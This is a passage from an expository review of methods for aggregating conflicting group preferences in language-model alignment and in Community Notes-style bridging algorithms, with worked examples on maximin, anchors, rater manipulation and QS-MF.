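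When two groups want opposite answers to the same prompt, no single policy can give each group what a separately trained model would. The authors call this an impossibility result, but it doesn't show that maximin avoids the loss. The rule determines how the groups share that loss.

The training objective is to find the policy π that maximises

min over groups u of [average r_u under π] − β · (distance of π from the starting model),

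where r_u is group u's reward model. At each step, the algorithm finds the group whose average reward is currently lowest and updates the policy towards that group's reward model. It then recalculates the averages, and another group may become the lowest.

The minimum applies to each group's average over all prompts and answers, not to each answer separately. A policy could therefore give X-sided answers on half the topics and Y-sided answers on the other half. With approval scores, each group would average 0.5 under that mixture, so always giving the balanced answer would still be better, at 0.7. But suppose the group reward models score the X-sided, balanced and Y-sided answers 2, 0 and −2 for X, and −2, 0 and 2 for Y. An even mixture of the one-sided answers then gives both groups an average of 0, the same as the balanced answer. If the starting model is equally likely to give each of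 the three answers, the best policy under the objective is to leave the model unchanged, so two-thirds of its answers remain one-sided.

In the first experiment, Chakraborty and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small language model, to write film reviews. Simulated raters who preferred positive reviews supplied 80% of the data, and raters who preferred short ones supplied the other 20%. Training with a single reward model made the reviews positive but long, whereas MaxMin-RLHF made them positive and short. A review can easily be both, so the experiment shows that MaxMin-RLHF can satisfy a preference that a single reward model neglects, but it doesn't show how the method handles preferences that conflict.

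The second experiment used Tulu2-7B, a larger open model, and the GPT-4-simulated raters from the clustering test. One pair of groups was split between easy and expert answers, another between concise and informative ones, and a third between friendly and unfriendly ones. As the second group's share in each pair fell, a single reward model predicted that group's choices less accurately. Accuracy on the expert group's choices fell from 70.4% when the two groups were equal in size to 42.0% when the easy group was ten times larger. Accuracy on the easy group's choices rose from 66.8% to 71.6%.

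The researchers then compared trained models with the original Tulu2-7B on 50 prompts, with GPT-4 as the judge. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each trained model won according to each group's preference.

| Group | MaxMin-RLHF | Single reward, 1:1 | Single reward, 10:1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (larger) | 57.5 | 56.0 | 55.1 |
| Expert (smaller) | 60.0 | 52.0 | 45.1 |
| Concise (larger) | 54.5 | 53.7 | 54.0 |
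| Informative (smaller) | 56.0 | 54.0 | 46.0 |
| Friendly (larger) | 57.8 | 55.9 | 56.0 |
| Unfriendly (smaller) | 55.6 | 52.6 | 45.0 |

Compared with the 10-to-1 model, MaxMin-RLHF raised the smaller group's win rate by 10 to 15 points without lowering the larger group's. But training a single reward model on equal numbers of raters from each group, instead of 10 to 1, produced 46% to 80% of that gain. The MaxMin reward models also learned from equal numbers of raters, so the 1-to-1 column is the fairer comparison.

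MaxMin-RLHF scored 0.8 to 8 points higher than that column in all six rows. With only 50 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 7 points, so the individual differences are weak evidence. The same model beat the original at being both friendly and unfriendly, which suggests that GPT-4's judgments partly reflected general quality. None of the simulated groups disagreed about politics.

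### Group Robust Preference Optimization

*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes a related method that uses no separate reward models. It trains the language model directly on comparisons, as DPO does, but minimises the loss of whichever group has the highest loss. The method is unrelated to group relative policy optimisation, which is also abbreviated GRPO.

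The algorithm gives each group a weight. At each step, it draws one rater's comparison, measures the model's loss on it, and raises the weight of the rater's group by an amount that grows with the loss. It then updates the language model in proportion to the group's weight. A correction for group size prevents groups with little data from falling behind just because the algorithm draws their comparisons less often.

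The method also adds the rater's group to the prompt, so the model can learn to give answers that favor whichever group the prompt mentions. The groups then don't need to agree on an answer, and the rule mostly determines which group receives more training effort. A developer who needs one answer for everybody would have to remove the label, and the groups' interests would conflict again.

Ramesh and colleagues tested the method on survey questions from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, using 309 to 712 questions per country. They treated each country's most popular option as the preferred answer and a random alternative as the rejected one. They compared a squared-loss version of their method with the same training without group weights, using Gemma-2B, a small open model from Google. Over five runs, the group-weighted version had lower loss and higher accuracy for the worst-off country,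 and smaller gaps between countries.

The two countries with the lowest initial accuracy received more weight during training. If the paper numbers the countries in the order it lists them, these were Egypt and Japan, so a shortage of data is unlikely to explain their low accuracy. The experiment ignores divisions within countries, because an option that 51% of a country chose counted the same as one that 95% chose.

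A group's loss can be high because its raters are inconsistent, even if the model doesn't neglect the group. If the raters choose at random, the loss on their comparisons can't reliably fall below 0.69, the loss from predicting 50% every time. The algorithm would keep adding weight to that group without any benefit, so a developer should check raters' consistency first. The researchers warn that a worst-case objective may be too conservative and lower average performance, and they offer a variant that balances worst-case and average performance.

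### Between the mean and the minimum

Park and colleagues describe a family of rules that includes intermediate choices. If rater i gives an answer the reward r_i, its combined score is

(1/α) · log(average over raters of e^(α·r_i)).

As α approaches zero, the combined reward approaches the ordinary mean of the groups' rewards. It approaches the minimum as α becomes very negative and the maximum as α becomes very positive. Adding the same amount to every reward leaves the order of the answers unchanged, but multiplying every reward by the same positive number can change it, so a suitable α depends on the units of the rewards.

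In the running example, the balanced answer scores 0.70 whatever α is, because everyone approves of it equally. The X-sided answer scores 0.74 when α is 0, 0.68 when α is −1 and 0.26 when α is −10. The two answers tie when α is about −0.7. A developer can therefore favour the worse-off group without giving it complete control. The formula doesn't determine how much favour is fair, so the developer has to choose α and justify the choice.

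Rules close to the minimum also give raters a strong reason to exaggerate. Park and colleagues give an example in which raters divide 100% between two answers according to how much they like each. One rater's honest opinion is 60% for the first answer and 40% for the second, while all the others would give 20% and 80%. The minimum rule takes the lowest figure for each answer, 20% and 40%, and rescales them to 33% and 67%. If the first rater instead claims 87% and 13%, the rescaled result becomes about 60% and 40%, which is that rater's real opinion. This works no matter how many other raters there are, whereas with a hundred raters and an ordinary average, the same lie would move the result by less than one percentage point.

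A group can do the same in the running example. If Y's members claim to give the X-sided answer 0 and the balanced one 0.05, those become the two answers' maximin scores, and the Y-sided answer wins with only the 0.1 that X gives it. If X's members exaggerate in the same way, the balanced answer wins again, but no one can tell from the scores that both groups like it.

To discourage this, Park and colleagues propose charging raters for the effect of their reports on everyone else. A rater's charge is the distance between the combined result and the other raters' opinions, minus the smallest that distance could have been without this rater. They prove that if raters care only about the charge and how close the result is to their own opinion, each rater does best by reporting honestly, whatever the others report.

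The researchers suggest that a government could impose the charges or that companies could adjust raters' pay. Either would be hard to apply to ordinary crowdwork. The guarantee also covers only raters who act individually. Payment schemes of this type are vulnerable to raters who coordinate their reports. This is a serious weakness when the raters belong to organised political groups.

### Axioms and distortion

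Social choice theory evaluates voting rules by axioms, which are conditions that a reasonable rule should meet. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) shows that the Bradley–Terry model and broad generalisations of it fail two basic axioms.

The first axiom is pairwise majority consistency. If majorities prefer A to B, B to C and A to C, the rule should rank them A, B, C. Suppose sixty raters rank the X-sided answer first, the balanced one second and the Y-sided one last, while forty rank the balanced answer first, the Y-sided one second and the X-sided one last. The X-sided answer beats each alternative by 60 to 40, so the axiom requires it to come first. But the balanced answer wins 70% of its comparisons overall and the X-sided one 60%, so the Bradley–Terry model puts the balanced answer first, in line with its Borda count. Many people would prefer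 that result, so breaking this axiom isn't always a fault.

The second axiom, Pareto optimality, says that if every rater prefers one answer to another, the rule should rank the preferred answer higher. This axiom is much harder to give up. The Bradley–Terry model satisfies it when each answer can have any score and raters compare every pair equally often. The model can violate it when it calculates scores as a weighted sum of the answers' features, as the last layer of a reward model does.

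In a hypothetical case, a hundred raters all like clarity, but eighty prefer answers that lean towards X and twenty prefer answers that lean away from it. All of them care more about an answer's political leaning than its clarity. Each rater compares every pair from a set of four answers.

| Answer | Leaning towards X | Clarity | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Neutral, slightly clearer | 0 | 0.1 | −0.10 |
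| Mildly X-sided | 1 | 0 | 0.68 |
| Strongly X-sided | 4 | 1 | 1.72 |

The model gives the clearer neutral answer a lower score than the other neutral one, even though every rater prefers it. The strongly X-sided answer leans four times as far as the mild one, but both win 80% of their comparisons with the neutral answer. Based on leaning alone, the model would predict too many wins for the strong answer. That answer is also the clearest, so the best fit lowers its score by giving clarity a negative weight.

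Ge and colleagues construct an alternative rule that meets both axioms, based on how many majority contests each answer wins. Their analysis assumes the features are fixed, but training a large reward model also changes the features. They prove that these failures can happen but don't show how often they do.

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) study how much average benefit a method can lose by learning from comparisons. They define distortion as the worst-case ratio of the highest average benefit any permitted policy could achieve to the average benefit of the trained policy. In the running example with a 60 to 40 split, the pooled reward model favours the X-sided answer, which has an average approval of 0.58, over the balanced answer, which has 0.70. The ratio in this case is about 1.2.

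The bounds depend on b, which measures how reliably people choose the answer that benefits them more. With b at 10, a person who values two answers at 0.6 and 0.5 picks the better one 73% of the time. For large b, the distortion of RLHF and DPO is at least about b, even with no penalty for moving away from the starting model. With that penalty, the distortion can grow exponentially in b or have no upper bound, depending on which pairs people compare.

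Nash learning from human feedback achieves the best possible guarantee, which is about b/2. It searches for a policy whose answers people prefer at least half the time to those of any other policy. Its better worst case doesn't always lead to a better result. In the 60-to-40 example, the X-sided answer beats both alternatives, so Nash learning would also select it and get the same 0.58. Distortion measures only the average across people, so a method can score well while one group gets very little.

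### Personal reward models and shared answers

If no common rule suits everybody, a developer could train a separate reward model for each person or group. In the running example, X's members would see the X-sided answer and Y's members would see the Y-sided one. Approval would be 0.9 in both groups, compared with 0.7 for the balanced answer.

*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) makes the general case for this approach. If 60% of people want direct answers and 40% want caveats, a single model serves the 40% badly, even though it could answer each group differently. People in the minority on several matters, such as formality, detail and tone, get a model that suits them on none of these. The paper also cites gains of 15% to 30% for personalised models on LaMP, a benchmark with tasks such as writing headlines in a particular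 author's style. These gains are good evidence for adapting style, but they don't show that people are better off with answers that match their politics.

One objection to personalising models is that a society needs shared standards. If everyone's model behaves differently, regulators can't easily audit it, and people have less information in common when they argue. Gârbacea replies that developers may personalise style, length and technical level freely, but must keep factual accuracy, safety information and protection against harm to others the same for everyone. On value-laden topics, they may personalise only with transparency, user control and safeguards against reinforcing harmful patterns.

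The disputes that divide X and Y mostly belong in that middle category, where the risks are hardest to manage. Gârbacea acknowledges that a model that learns each user's politics could keep confirming their beliefs or use its knowledge to manipulate them. A single model for all users could instead make opinion more uniform. Gârbacea cites a study in which essays that stayed neutral on contested questions became nearly 70% more common after people had used language models extensively.

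Some outputs also have to be the same for everyone, such as a note under a public post, a summary at the top of a news page or a government chatbot's description of a law. A chatbot needs a default answer for new users whose preferences are unknown. Even a personalised system needs common limits on what it may adapt, and groups may disagree about those limits as strongly as they do about the answers. Personal reward models can reduce the number of questions that need a common rule, but the developer still has to choose one for these cases.

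## Scoring by approval from people who usually disagree

When one answer has to serve everyone, a developer can favour answers that people on opposing sides approve of. Researchers call this approach bridging. It ranks items by support from people who usually disagree with each other instead of by total support. Social platforms already use it to choose which user-written corrections to show, so it has a track record with real, politically divided raters.

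In Asterisk's *The Making of Community Notes*, Keith Coleman, who led the project at Twitter (now X), recalls testing prototypes around early 2020. COVID soon became a polarising subject on which the team could check whether people who normally disagree would find the same note helpful. Twitter launched the system as Birdwatch in 2021, and Stefan Wojcik and colleagues at the company published the scoring method in 2022. In 2023, Aviv Ovadya and Luke Thorburn described a wider family of bridging systems, designed to increase trust and understanding across divides. Their examples include social media feeds, public consultations and facilitated discussions.

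Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) report in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* that Facebook and TikTok use the same core algorithm as X. Meta has introduced the feature on Facebook, Instagram and Threads, according to its *Community Notes* page.

### Multiplying the groups' approval

Polis, a consultation platform that groups participants by their votes, uses a simple bridging score called group-informed consensus. It multiplies the groups' agreement rates, regardless of group size, so a statement scores well only if every group tends to agree with it. In the running example, the X-sided and Y-sided answers each score 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, while the balanced answer scores 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49.

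An agreement rate based on one or two votes could be misleadingly high or low, so Polis adds one to each group's count of agreements and two to its count of votes. If only one member of group Y votes on a statement and agrees with it, Y's rate is 2/3 instead of 1. If nobody in Y has voted, the rate is 1/2.

Group-informed consensus multiplies the groups' approval scores, so it ranks answers as Nash welfare does when every group has the same weight. It is less extreme than the maximin rule. If one answer has approval of 0.58 and 0.57 from two groups and another has 0.95 and 0.55, maximin ranks the first higher. Group-informed consensus ranks the second higher because the products are 0.33 and 0.52.

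The product depends on how many groups the developer recognises. If a clustering algorithm divided X into eight subgroups with identical views, the X-sided answer would score 0.9⁸ × 0.1 = 0.043 and the balanced one 0.7⁹ = 0.040, so the X-sided answer would now rank higher. Polis considers at most five groups, too few to reverse the order here, but a developer who allows more should check how much the ranking depends on the number of groups.

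### The item intercept in Community Notes

Community Notes computes a bridging score without dividing raters into groups. It applies matrix factorisation to the ratings and uses each note's intercept as the score. The intercept is the part of a note's appeal that isn't explained by how well its viewpoint matches the raters' viewpoints.

In the running example, with a global mean of 0.5 and rater factors of +1 for group X and −1 for group Y, the X-sided answer has an intercept of 0 and an item factor of 0.4. The balanced answer has an intercept of 0.2 and an item factor of 0.

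Ratings from both groups are enough to separate the intercept from the factor here, but ratings from only one group are not. If only X's raters have judged an answer, and they give it 0.9, any intercept and factor that add up to 0.4 would fit perfectly, such as an intercept of 0.4 and a factor of 0, or an intercept of 0 and a factor of 0.4.

The algorithm picks the pair with the lowest regularisation penalty, which increases with the size of the values. Truong and colleagues give the penalty weights as 0.15 for squared intercepts and 0.03 for squared factors. Because the penalty on an intercept is five times that on a factor of the same size, the algorithm picks an intercept of 0.07 and a factor of 0.33. One-sided support therefore goes mostly into the viewpoint term. Even if all of X's raters gave the answer 1, its intercept would be only 0.08. If Y's raters also gave X 0.9, the intercept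 would rise to 0.4. These figures assume enough ratings for the model to fit them almost exactly.

This protection works only if the model estimates each rater's position well. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) point out in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* that the model treats new raters as neutral until they have rated more notes. If the X raters in the one-sided case had factors of 0.2 instead of 1, the same ratings would produce an intercept of 0.33.

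### X's thresholds and filters

In X's code from June 2025, the basic rule publishes a note if its intercept is above 0.4 and its item factor is between −0.5 and 0.5. None of the three invented answers would qualify. With a global mean of 0.5, an answer would need an average approval above 0.9 across the two groups to qualify.

The 0.4 threshold is meaningful only for X's own fit. Truong and colleagues got a global mean of 0.17 when they ran X's algorithm on all the public ratings, while Goyal and colleagues got 0.585 from their own fit to political notes. A developer who borrows the formula must therefore choose a new threshold.

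X also restricts which ratings count. According to X's *Contributor Scores*, the platform uses a person's ratings only after they have made ten, and it filters out contributors whose helpfulness scores are too low. Truong and colleagues write that the algorithm also drops a rater's ratings if fewer than two-thirds of them match the status it assigns to the notes.

Raters can also mark a note as "Incorrect". In early March, X (2025) described a check for notes that get this mark surprisingly often from raters who would be expected to use it rarely. These notes must meet a higher threshold.

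Finally, X delays publication. In documentation from later that month, X says that every note waits at least 30 minutes to gather more ratings. A separate statistical model can extend the delay to as much as 180 minutes if it predicts that the note would soon lose its helpful status. Its inputs include:

- how the ratings divide among raters with factors above 0.3, below −0.3 and in between;
- whether many ratings arrived in a short burst;
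- the ratings of other notes on the same post.

The last input is there because people often react to the post as well as the note. Matrix factorisation still determines the final status.

Few notes pass all these tests. Truong and colleagues cite an analysis that found X published 8.3% of the notes submitted between January 2021 and January 2025, after an average delay of 26 hours.

### Moving the anchor

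In the running example, the neutral position for the intercepts, called the anchor, is the midpoint between the two groups. The developer could choose a different anchor.

One alternative is to measure positions from the raters' average, which is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6. This puts X's raters at 0.4 and Y's at −1.6. The X-sided answer keeps its factor of 0.4, but its intercept becomes 0.24. The model predicts 0.5 + 0.24 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.9 from group X and 0.5 + 0.24 − 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.1 from group Y. These predictions are the same as before, but the X-sided answer now ranks above the balanced one, whose intercept is still 0.2.

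Whenever the anchor moves,

new intercept = old intercept + anchor × item factor.

| Answer | Anchor at 0 | Anchor at 0.3 | Anchor at 0.5 | Anchor at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-sided | 0 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| Balanced | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Y-sided | 0 | −0.12 | −0.20 | −0.24 |

The X-sided and balanced answers tie when the anchor is 0.5. Beyond that point, the X-sided answer wins.

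An answer's intercept plus the global mean is the approval of a rater at the anchor. With the anchor at 0, this is 0.50 for the X-sided answer and 0.70 for the balanced one, which matches the equal-weight mean of the two groups. With the anchor at 0.6, it is 0.74 and 0.70, which matches the average over all hundred raters. So with only two groups, choosing an anchor is equivalent to choosing each group's weight.

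So a high intercept doesn't guarantee approval on both sides. With the anchor at 0, an answer that gets 1.0 from X and 0.45 from Y has an intercept of 0.225, higher than the balanced answer's, even though most of Y doesn't approve of it. Group-informed consensus ranks the balanced answer first, with a score of 0.49 to the other's 0.45. Community Notes' limit on the item factor is meant to exclude divisive notes, but this answer's factor is 0.275, well within the limit.

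### Why ratings alone can't fix the anchor

Gamba, Ha and colleagues (2026) prove in *Can Ideologues Agree on Quality?* that ratings contain no information about where the anchor belongs. For any two items with different factors, some choice of anchor reverses their order without changing any rating. A method that uses only the ratings must return the same ranking whichever anchor is correct, so it will be wrong in one of the two cases. The proof covers any scoring method and any number of ratings, provided the ratings follow the matrix factorisation model.

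An algorithm still has to return one answer, and the researchers work out which anchor standard regularisation selects. The penalty on rater factors is smallest when the raters' positions average zero, so it pulls the anchor towards the average rater. The penalty on item intercepts pulls it back towards the truly neutral position. The result is

anchor = μ / (1 + κ · (m/n) · v / τ²).

Here μ is the average rater's distance from true neutrality, κ is the penalty weight on item intercepts divided by the weight on rater factors, m and n are the numbers of items and raters, and v is the average squared item factor. The fit also determines τ, a scale that balances the sizes of the rater and item factors. Since the denominator is always greater than 1, the anchor lies between neutral and the average rater.

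The theorem assumes that:

- the ratings follow the model exactly, without random error or differences in leniency;
- the items' true quality scores and their factors both average zero;
- quality is unrelated to which side an item favours;
- the penalties are very small.

Under these conditions, the algorithm is guaranteed to rank items by true quality only if the average rater is neutral. The researchers compare this with Condorcet's jury theorem, in which a majority vote gives the correct answer if voters are unbiased on average.

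In the running example, the formula's result can depend heavily on technical settings. Suppose the midpoint between the groups is truly neutral, all hundred raters judge every answer, and the developer centres the ratings before fitting the model. The table gives the anchor for three answers, one of each kind, and for 300 answers, a hundred of each kind.

| Answers rated | Equal penalties | Intercept penalty five times larger |
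|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.57 | 0.49 |
| 300 | 0.41 | 0.17 |

With three answers and equal penalties, the anchor is past 0.5 and the X-sided answer wins. In the other three cases, the balanced answer wins. The raters and their opinions are the same in all four cases. An engineer who adjusted the penalty to improve predictions could change the winner without meaning to.

Gamba and colleagues checked the theorem on simulated ratings from 101 raters of 100 notes, with equal penalties. When the pool was only slightly skewed, the anchor was close to half the average rater's position. When the average rater was at 2, the theorem predicted an anchor of 0.80, and two estimation methods gave 0.72 and 0.78. The anchor also moved with the average rater in three tests where the ratings broke the model's assumptions, but in two of those tests the algorithm failed to recover quality even with a neutral average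 rater. The researchers have not yet validated the result on real Community Notes data.

The assumption that quality is unrelated to side may often fail. For example, if posts from one party contain more errors, notes correcting that party may be better on average. A very heavy penalty on intercepts then hides this difference, because it places the anchor wherever estimated quality looks unrelated to side. A very light penalty places the anchor at the average rater, whether or not quality is related to side. Gamba and colleagues conclude that the algorithm naturally aggregates preferences and recovers the truth only in special cases.

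### What outside information can settle

Information from outside the ratings, such as a set of examples scored by experts, can fix the anchor. If experts gave the X-sided answer 0.6 and the balanced one 0.7, they would be at 0.25 on the axis, because 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.6. Putting the anchor there gives the X-sided answer an intercept of 0.1, and the balanced answer scores higher. The score then takes on any political lean the experts have.

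Gamba and colleagues also suggest using visible signs of quality, such as whether a note cites sources. Moving the anchor can't change whether a citation exists. But a citation is only a rough sign of quality, since a note can cite a poor source or misrepresent a good one.

A platform can also require high approval from both sides. Items that meet this test have good intercepts and factors near zero, so their scores barely change with the anchor. The balanced answer, for example, scores 0.2 in every column of the earlier table. However, someone still has to choose the dividing line between the sides. This is easy when raters form two separate clusters, but if they are spread evenly along the axis, it is much like choosing the anchor.

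A developer who recruits the raters can also choose equal numbers from each group. With fifty from each, the average position in the running example is 0, so by the theorem, the anchor is at the midpoint for any penalty. X relies on volunteers, so it can't control their average position as directly. Its filters also affect the anchor, because removing raters changes the average position of those who remain.

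Placing the anchor midway between two groups makes sense for a dispute about values, if the aim is to give both groups equal weight. It is harder to defend for a factual dispute, where one group may be right.

### Errors in simulated ratings

Truong and colleagues tested how well Community Notes works when its assumptions about ratings are correct. They gave every simulated note a true helpfulness and a true political factor, generated ratings from the same equation the algorithm uses, and ran X's open-source code on those ratings. They could then compare the notes the code published with the notes it should have published.

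In a preliminary test, 2,000 raters each judged all 2,000 notes. The algorithm published all but 1.3% of the helpful notes, and 7.0% of the notes it published were unhelpful.

The main simulations had 20,000 notes, 10,750 raters and about 1.84 million ratings, with as many ratings per note and per rater as in real data. Less than 1% of all possible note-rater pairs had a rating. Even without polarisation or dishonest raters, the algorithm failed to publish 30% to 40% of the helpful notes. Missing ratings are a likely cause, although the notes' true helpfulness also varied more than in the preliminary test.

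Several kinds of honest behaviour made the results worse:

- When raters differed widely in leniency, more than 80% of helpful notes went unpublished.
- When the notes were highly polarised, almost 80% of the published ones were unhelpful.
- When people mostly rated notes from their own side, both kinds of error increased.

Both kinds of error fell when people mostly rated notes from the opposing side, which is what one would expect of a bridging algorithm.

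An error rate doesn't measure how bad the errors are, because a note that just misses the true threshold counts as unhelpful even if readers would find it useful. In the simplest version of the main simulation, the published notes were on average only about 1% less helpful than the ones perfect scoring would have picked, and the main harm was the loss of good notes.

These simulations used two equal-sized groups of raters, so the average rater was close to neutral. Any distortion from a skewed pool would therefore add to the errors.

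### Coordinated rating

Truong and colleagues then added raters who deliberately marked helpful notes as unhelpful. When about 12% of raters did this to every helpful note, the algorithm stopped publishing helpful notes. X's filter removes raters who often disagree with the final statuses. It worked while the dishonest raters were few, but it kept their ratings once there were enough of them to change the statuses.

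In a simulation, dishonest raters who made up about 20% of all raters and targeted only one side's notes could suppress nearly all of that side's helpful notes without affecting the other side's. If honest raters were polarised or chose which notes to rate by side, as little as 5% was enough to suppress most of the targeted side's helpful notes. The real share needed could be higher or lower.

A platform might notice the effect, since the share of targeted notes that the algorithm published fell from about 20% to 1% in the simulation. But to check for such a fall, the platform would need an independent way to classify which side each note favours, because the algorithm's own estimates become less accurate during an attack.

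There is some evidence that people try to coordinate ratings. *As Tech Companies Further Embrace Community Notes*, by Tow Center researchers in Columbia Journalism Review, describes more than twenty appeals on messaging channels for subscribers to rate particular notes as unhelpful. One of those notes had already been displayed and lost its helpful status about a day later. The timing suggests that the appeal may have contributed, but many notes lose that status without any known campaign. Chuai and colleagues, who studied such losses, conclude that systems of this kind are vulnerable to polarised rating.

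### Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization

Giving more influence to careful raters could reduce both the number of ratings a note needs and the effect of bad ratings, but it may also reward partisans whose ratings are easy to predict. When Goyal and colleagues weighted Community Notes raters by how closely the standard model predicted their ratings, the weights rose sharply towards the political extremes.

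Their alternative, Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization (QS-MF), adds one number for each rater:

rating = global mean + rater leniency + sensitivity × item intercept + rater factor × item factor.

Sensitivity measures how strongly a person's ratings follow the item intercept. The standard model is the special case in which everyone's sensitivity is 1. In QS-MF, sensitivity can't be negative, and a penalty keeps each value near 1 unless there is enough evidence to move it.

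The algorithm alternates between holding the sensitivities fixed while it fits the other terms and re-estimating the sensitivities. To re-estimate them, it subtracts the global mean, the rater's leniency and the viewpoint match from each rating, then measures how closely the remainder follows the item intercepts. A rater who always backs their own side gets a low sensitivity, because little of their remainder follows the intercepts.

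Suppose three raters judge a note, and their remainders are 0.3, 0.3 and −0.3. The standard model averages them to get an intercept of 0.10. QS-MF multiplies each remainder by the rater's sensitivity and divides the total by the sum of the squared sensitivities. If the third rater has a sensitivity of 0.2 and the others have 1, the intercept, leaving aside the penalty, is (0.3 + 0.3 − 0.06) / (1 + 1 + 0.04) = 0.26.

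Goyal and colleagues fitted the model to 45 million ratings of political notes from the six months before the 2024 US presidential election. To check whether sensitivity is a stable trait, they split each person's ratings in half at random and estimated it from each half. The two estimates had a correlation of 0.41 overall and 0.89 for people with at least 500 ratings. The adjustment was mild for most raters, with a median weight 1.01 times the standard one, but the lowest 1% had weights of at most 0.48.

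The method doesn't appear to favour one political side. Average sensitivity was 0.98 on one side of the axis and 1.01 on the other, and it was only weakly related to how extreme a rater was.

QS-MF needed 26% to 40% fewer ratings than the standard model to reach the same accuracy on heavily rated notes. Accuracy here means closeness to the same model's estimate after more ratings had arrived, so a model that settled quickly on a wrong score would also do well.

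A simulation in which each note's true quality is known gives a better check. The researchers kept the real pattern of who rated which note but generated new ratings. Some simulated raters ignored quality and rated by political side, at random, or always the same way. The table shows the average squared error in estimated quality, after putting true and estimated quality on the same scale.

| Raters who ignore quality | Standard model | QS-MF |
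|---|---|---|
| None | 0.107 | 0.101 |
| 10% | 0.128 | 0.111 |
| 30% | 0.194 | 0.143 |
| 50% | 0.324 | 0.204 |

The improvement is small when everyone rates honestly and grows as more raters ignore quality. A randomly chosen good rater also had a higher estimated sensitivity than a randomly chosen bad one at least about 95% of the time.

Goyal and colleagues also added coordinated low ratings to the real data. The average squared change in the targeted notes' scores was 8% to 39% smaller under QS-MF, so the method reduces the damage but doesn't prevent it. A small change could still push a note that is close to the publication threshold below it. The researchers acknowledge that people have a reason to manipulate a reputation score of this kind.

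QS-MF also doesn't determine where the anchor should be. In the running example, a sensitivity of 1 fits every rater perfectly wherever the anchor is, so the extra term doesn't favour any position. The simulation couldn't have revealed this problem, because it drew raters' positions from a distribution centred on zero. A developer with a skewed pool of raters would need to set the anchor separately.

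### Scoring a chatbot's answers

X has already applied its scoring to text written by AI. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* explains that AI accounts began writing notes in late 2025 and that human raters judge these notes like any others. X had enrolled 27 AI accounts by the time of the study. But the notes are short factual corrections, which differ in several ways from a chatbot's answer to a political question.

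The score is supposed to measure different things for notes and for chatbot answers on contested values. A platform can compare a note with a fact-checker's verdict and treat the note's intercept as an estimate of accuracy, but no such verdict exists on whether abortion should be legal. Gamba and colleagues suggest that quality could instead mean a family of equally valid standards, each tied to a different viewpoint, with an explicit rule for choosing among them. The score for a chatbot's answer then depends on the developer's decision about whose approval counts, which the developer should state and defend.

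X can also show no note at all. Truong and colleagues cite figures showing that only 13.55% of posts with a proposed note got one that raters found helpful. A chatbot has to reply, even if only to decline, so the developer needs a ranking of the available answers more than a threshold. The balanced answer, with an intercept of 0.2, would score too low for publication on X but could still be the best reply available.

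Bridging may also favour vague answers. Suppose an evasive reply to the contested question gets 0.72 from both groups because it contains nothing to object to. With the anchor at 0, its intercept is 0.22, which is higher than the balanced answer's. An accurate reply that gets 0.95 from X and 0.35 from Y has an intercept of 0.15, lower than either. Similarly, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that notes on polarising subjects are less likely to appear. A developer can reduce the risk by checking factual claims separately and asking raters whether an answer is informative as well as whether they approve of it.

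Many people also rate the same note, whereas a chatbot may write a new answer for each user, and most of these answers will never be rated. Matrix factorisation can't give unrated answers an intercept, so a developer who wants to use bridging in training needs a model that predicts the score from the text.

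## Training the reward model and the language model

To use cross-group approval in training, a developer needs a reward model that can score answers nobody has rated. One option is to train the model to predict an answer's combined score directly, such as its maximin score or item intercept. The other is to train it to predict how each group or person would rate the answer, then apply the combining rule to those predictions.

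### Direct scoring and group prediction

Direct scoring is simpler. Under maximin, the developer labels the X-sided answer 0.1 and the balanced one 0.7, and trains the reward model to predict these labels from the text. The model outputs one number per answer, as an ordinary reward model does, so the rest of the training process stays the same. But the developer can label only answers that both groups have rated, and changing the rule means relabelling the data and training the reward model again.

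Predicting each group's approval separately lets the developer change the rule for combining the predictions. If the reward model predicts approval of 0.9 from X and 0.1 from Y, the developer can calculate the mean, the product or the minimum from those two numbers. Answers that only X has rated can still help train the prediction for X. The developer can also see which group objects to an answer, whereas a maximin score of 0.1 doesn't show whether X, Y or both dislike it.

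The rule is easiest to change before policy training. Reinforcement learning trains the language model on one rule, so switching to another means repeating that training, though the ratings and reward model can be reused. A system that generates several answers to each request and uses the rule to pick one can switch rules immediately.

Combining separate predictions adds its own errors. Suppose the reward model can't identify which side an answer favours, perhaps because the answer quotes a commentator missing from the training data. Half of such answers get 0.9 from group X and 0.1 from group Y, and the other half get the reverse. The best prediction for each group's rating is then 0.5.

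| Rule | Direct scoring | Group prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight mean | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Product | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| Maximin | 0.10 | 0.50 |

Direct scoring gives the correct figure in all three rows. Group prediction gives the correct mean but makes these divisive answers look fairly acceptable under the other two rules. To avoid this, the reward model could predict likely pairs of ratings, such as 0.9 with 0.1, and the developer could average the pairs' combined scores.

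Random prediction errors have the opposite effect on balanced answers. If both groups' true approval is 0.7 and each prediction has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.1, the lower of the two predictions averages 0.64. The X-sided answer's minimum still averages 0.10, because the prediction for Y is almost always the lower one. These errors therefore narrow the balanced answer's lead under maximin.

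### Reward models that predict a spread

Some reward models predict how much opinions of an answer vary as well as its average score, and they don't need to know which group each rater belongs to. In the version that Fang and colleagues study, opinions of an answer follow a bell curve with mean r and standard deviation s. The chance that answer A beats answer B is

P(A beats B) = Φ((r_A − r_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²)),

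where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. A larger spread moves the chance towards 50%.

Comparisons alone can't determine both r and s, because doubling every r and every s, or adding a constant to every r, leaves all the predicted choices unchanged. Fang and colleagues therefore add two yes-or-no labels to each answer, one for whether it exceeds a low quality threshold and one for whether it exceeds a high one. They call these thresholds anchors, but the thresholds are unrelated to the neutral position on an axis of disagreement.

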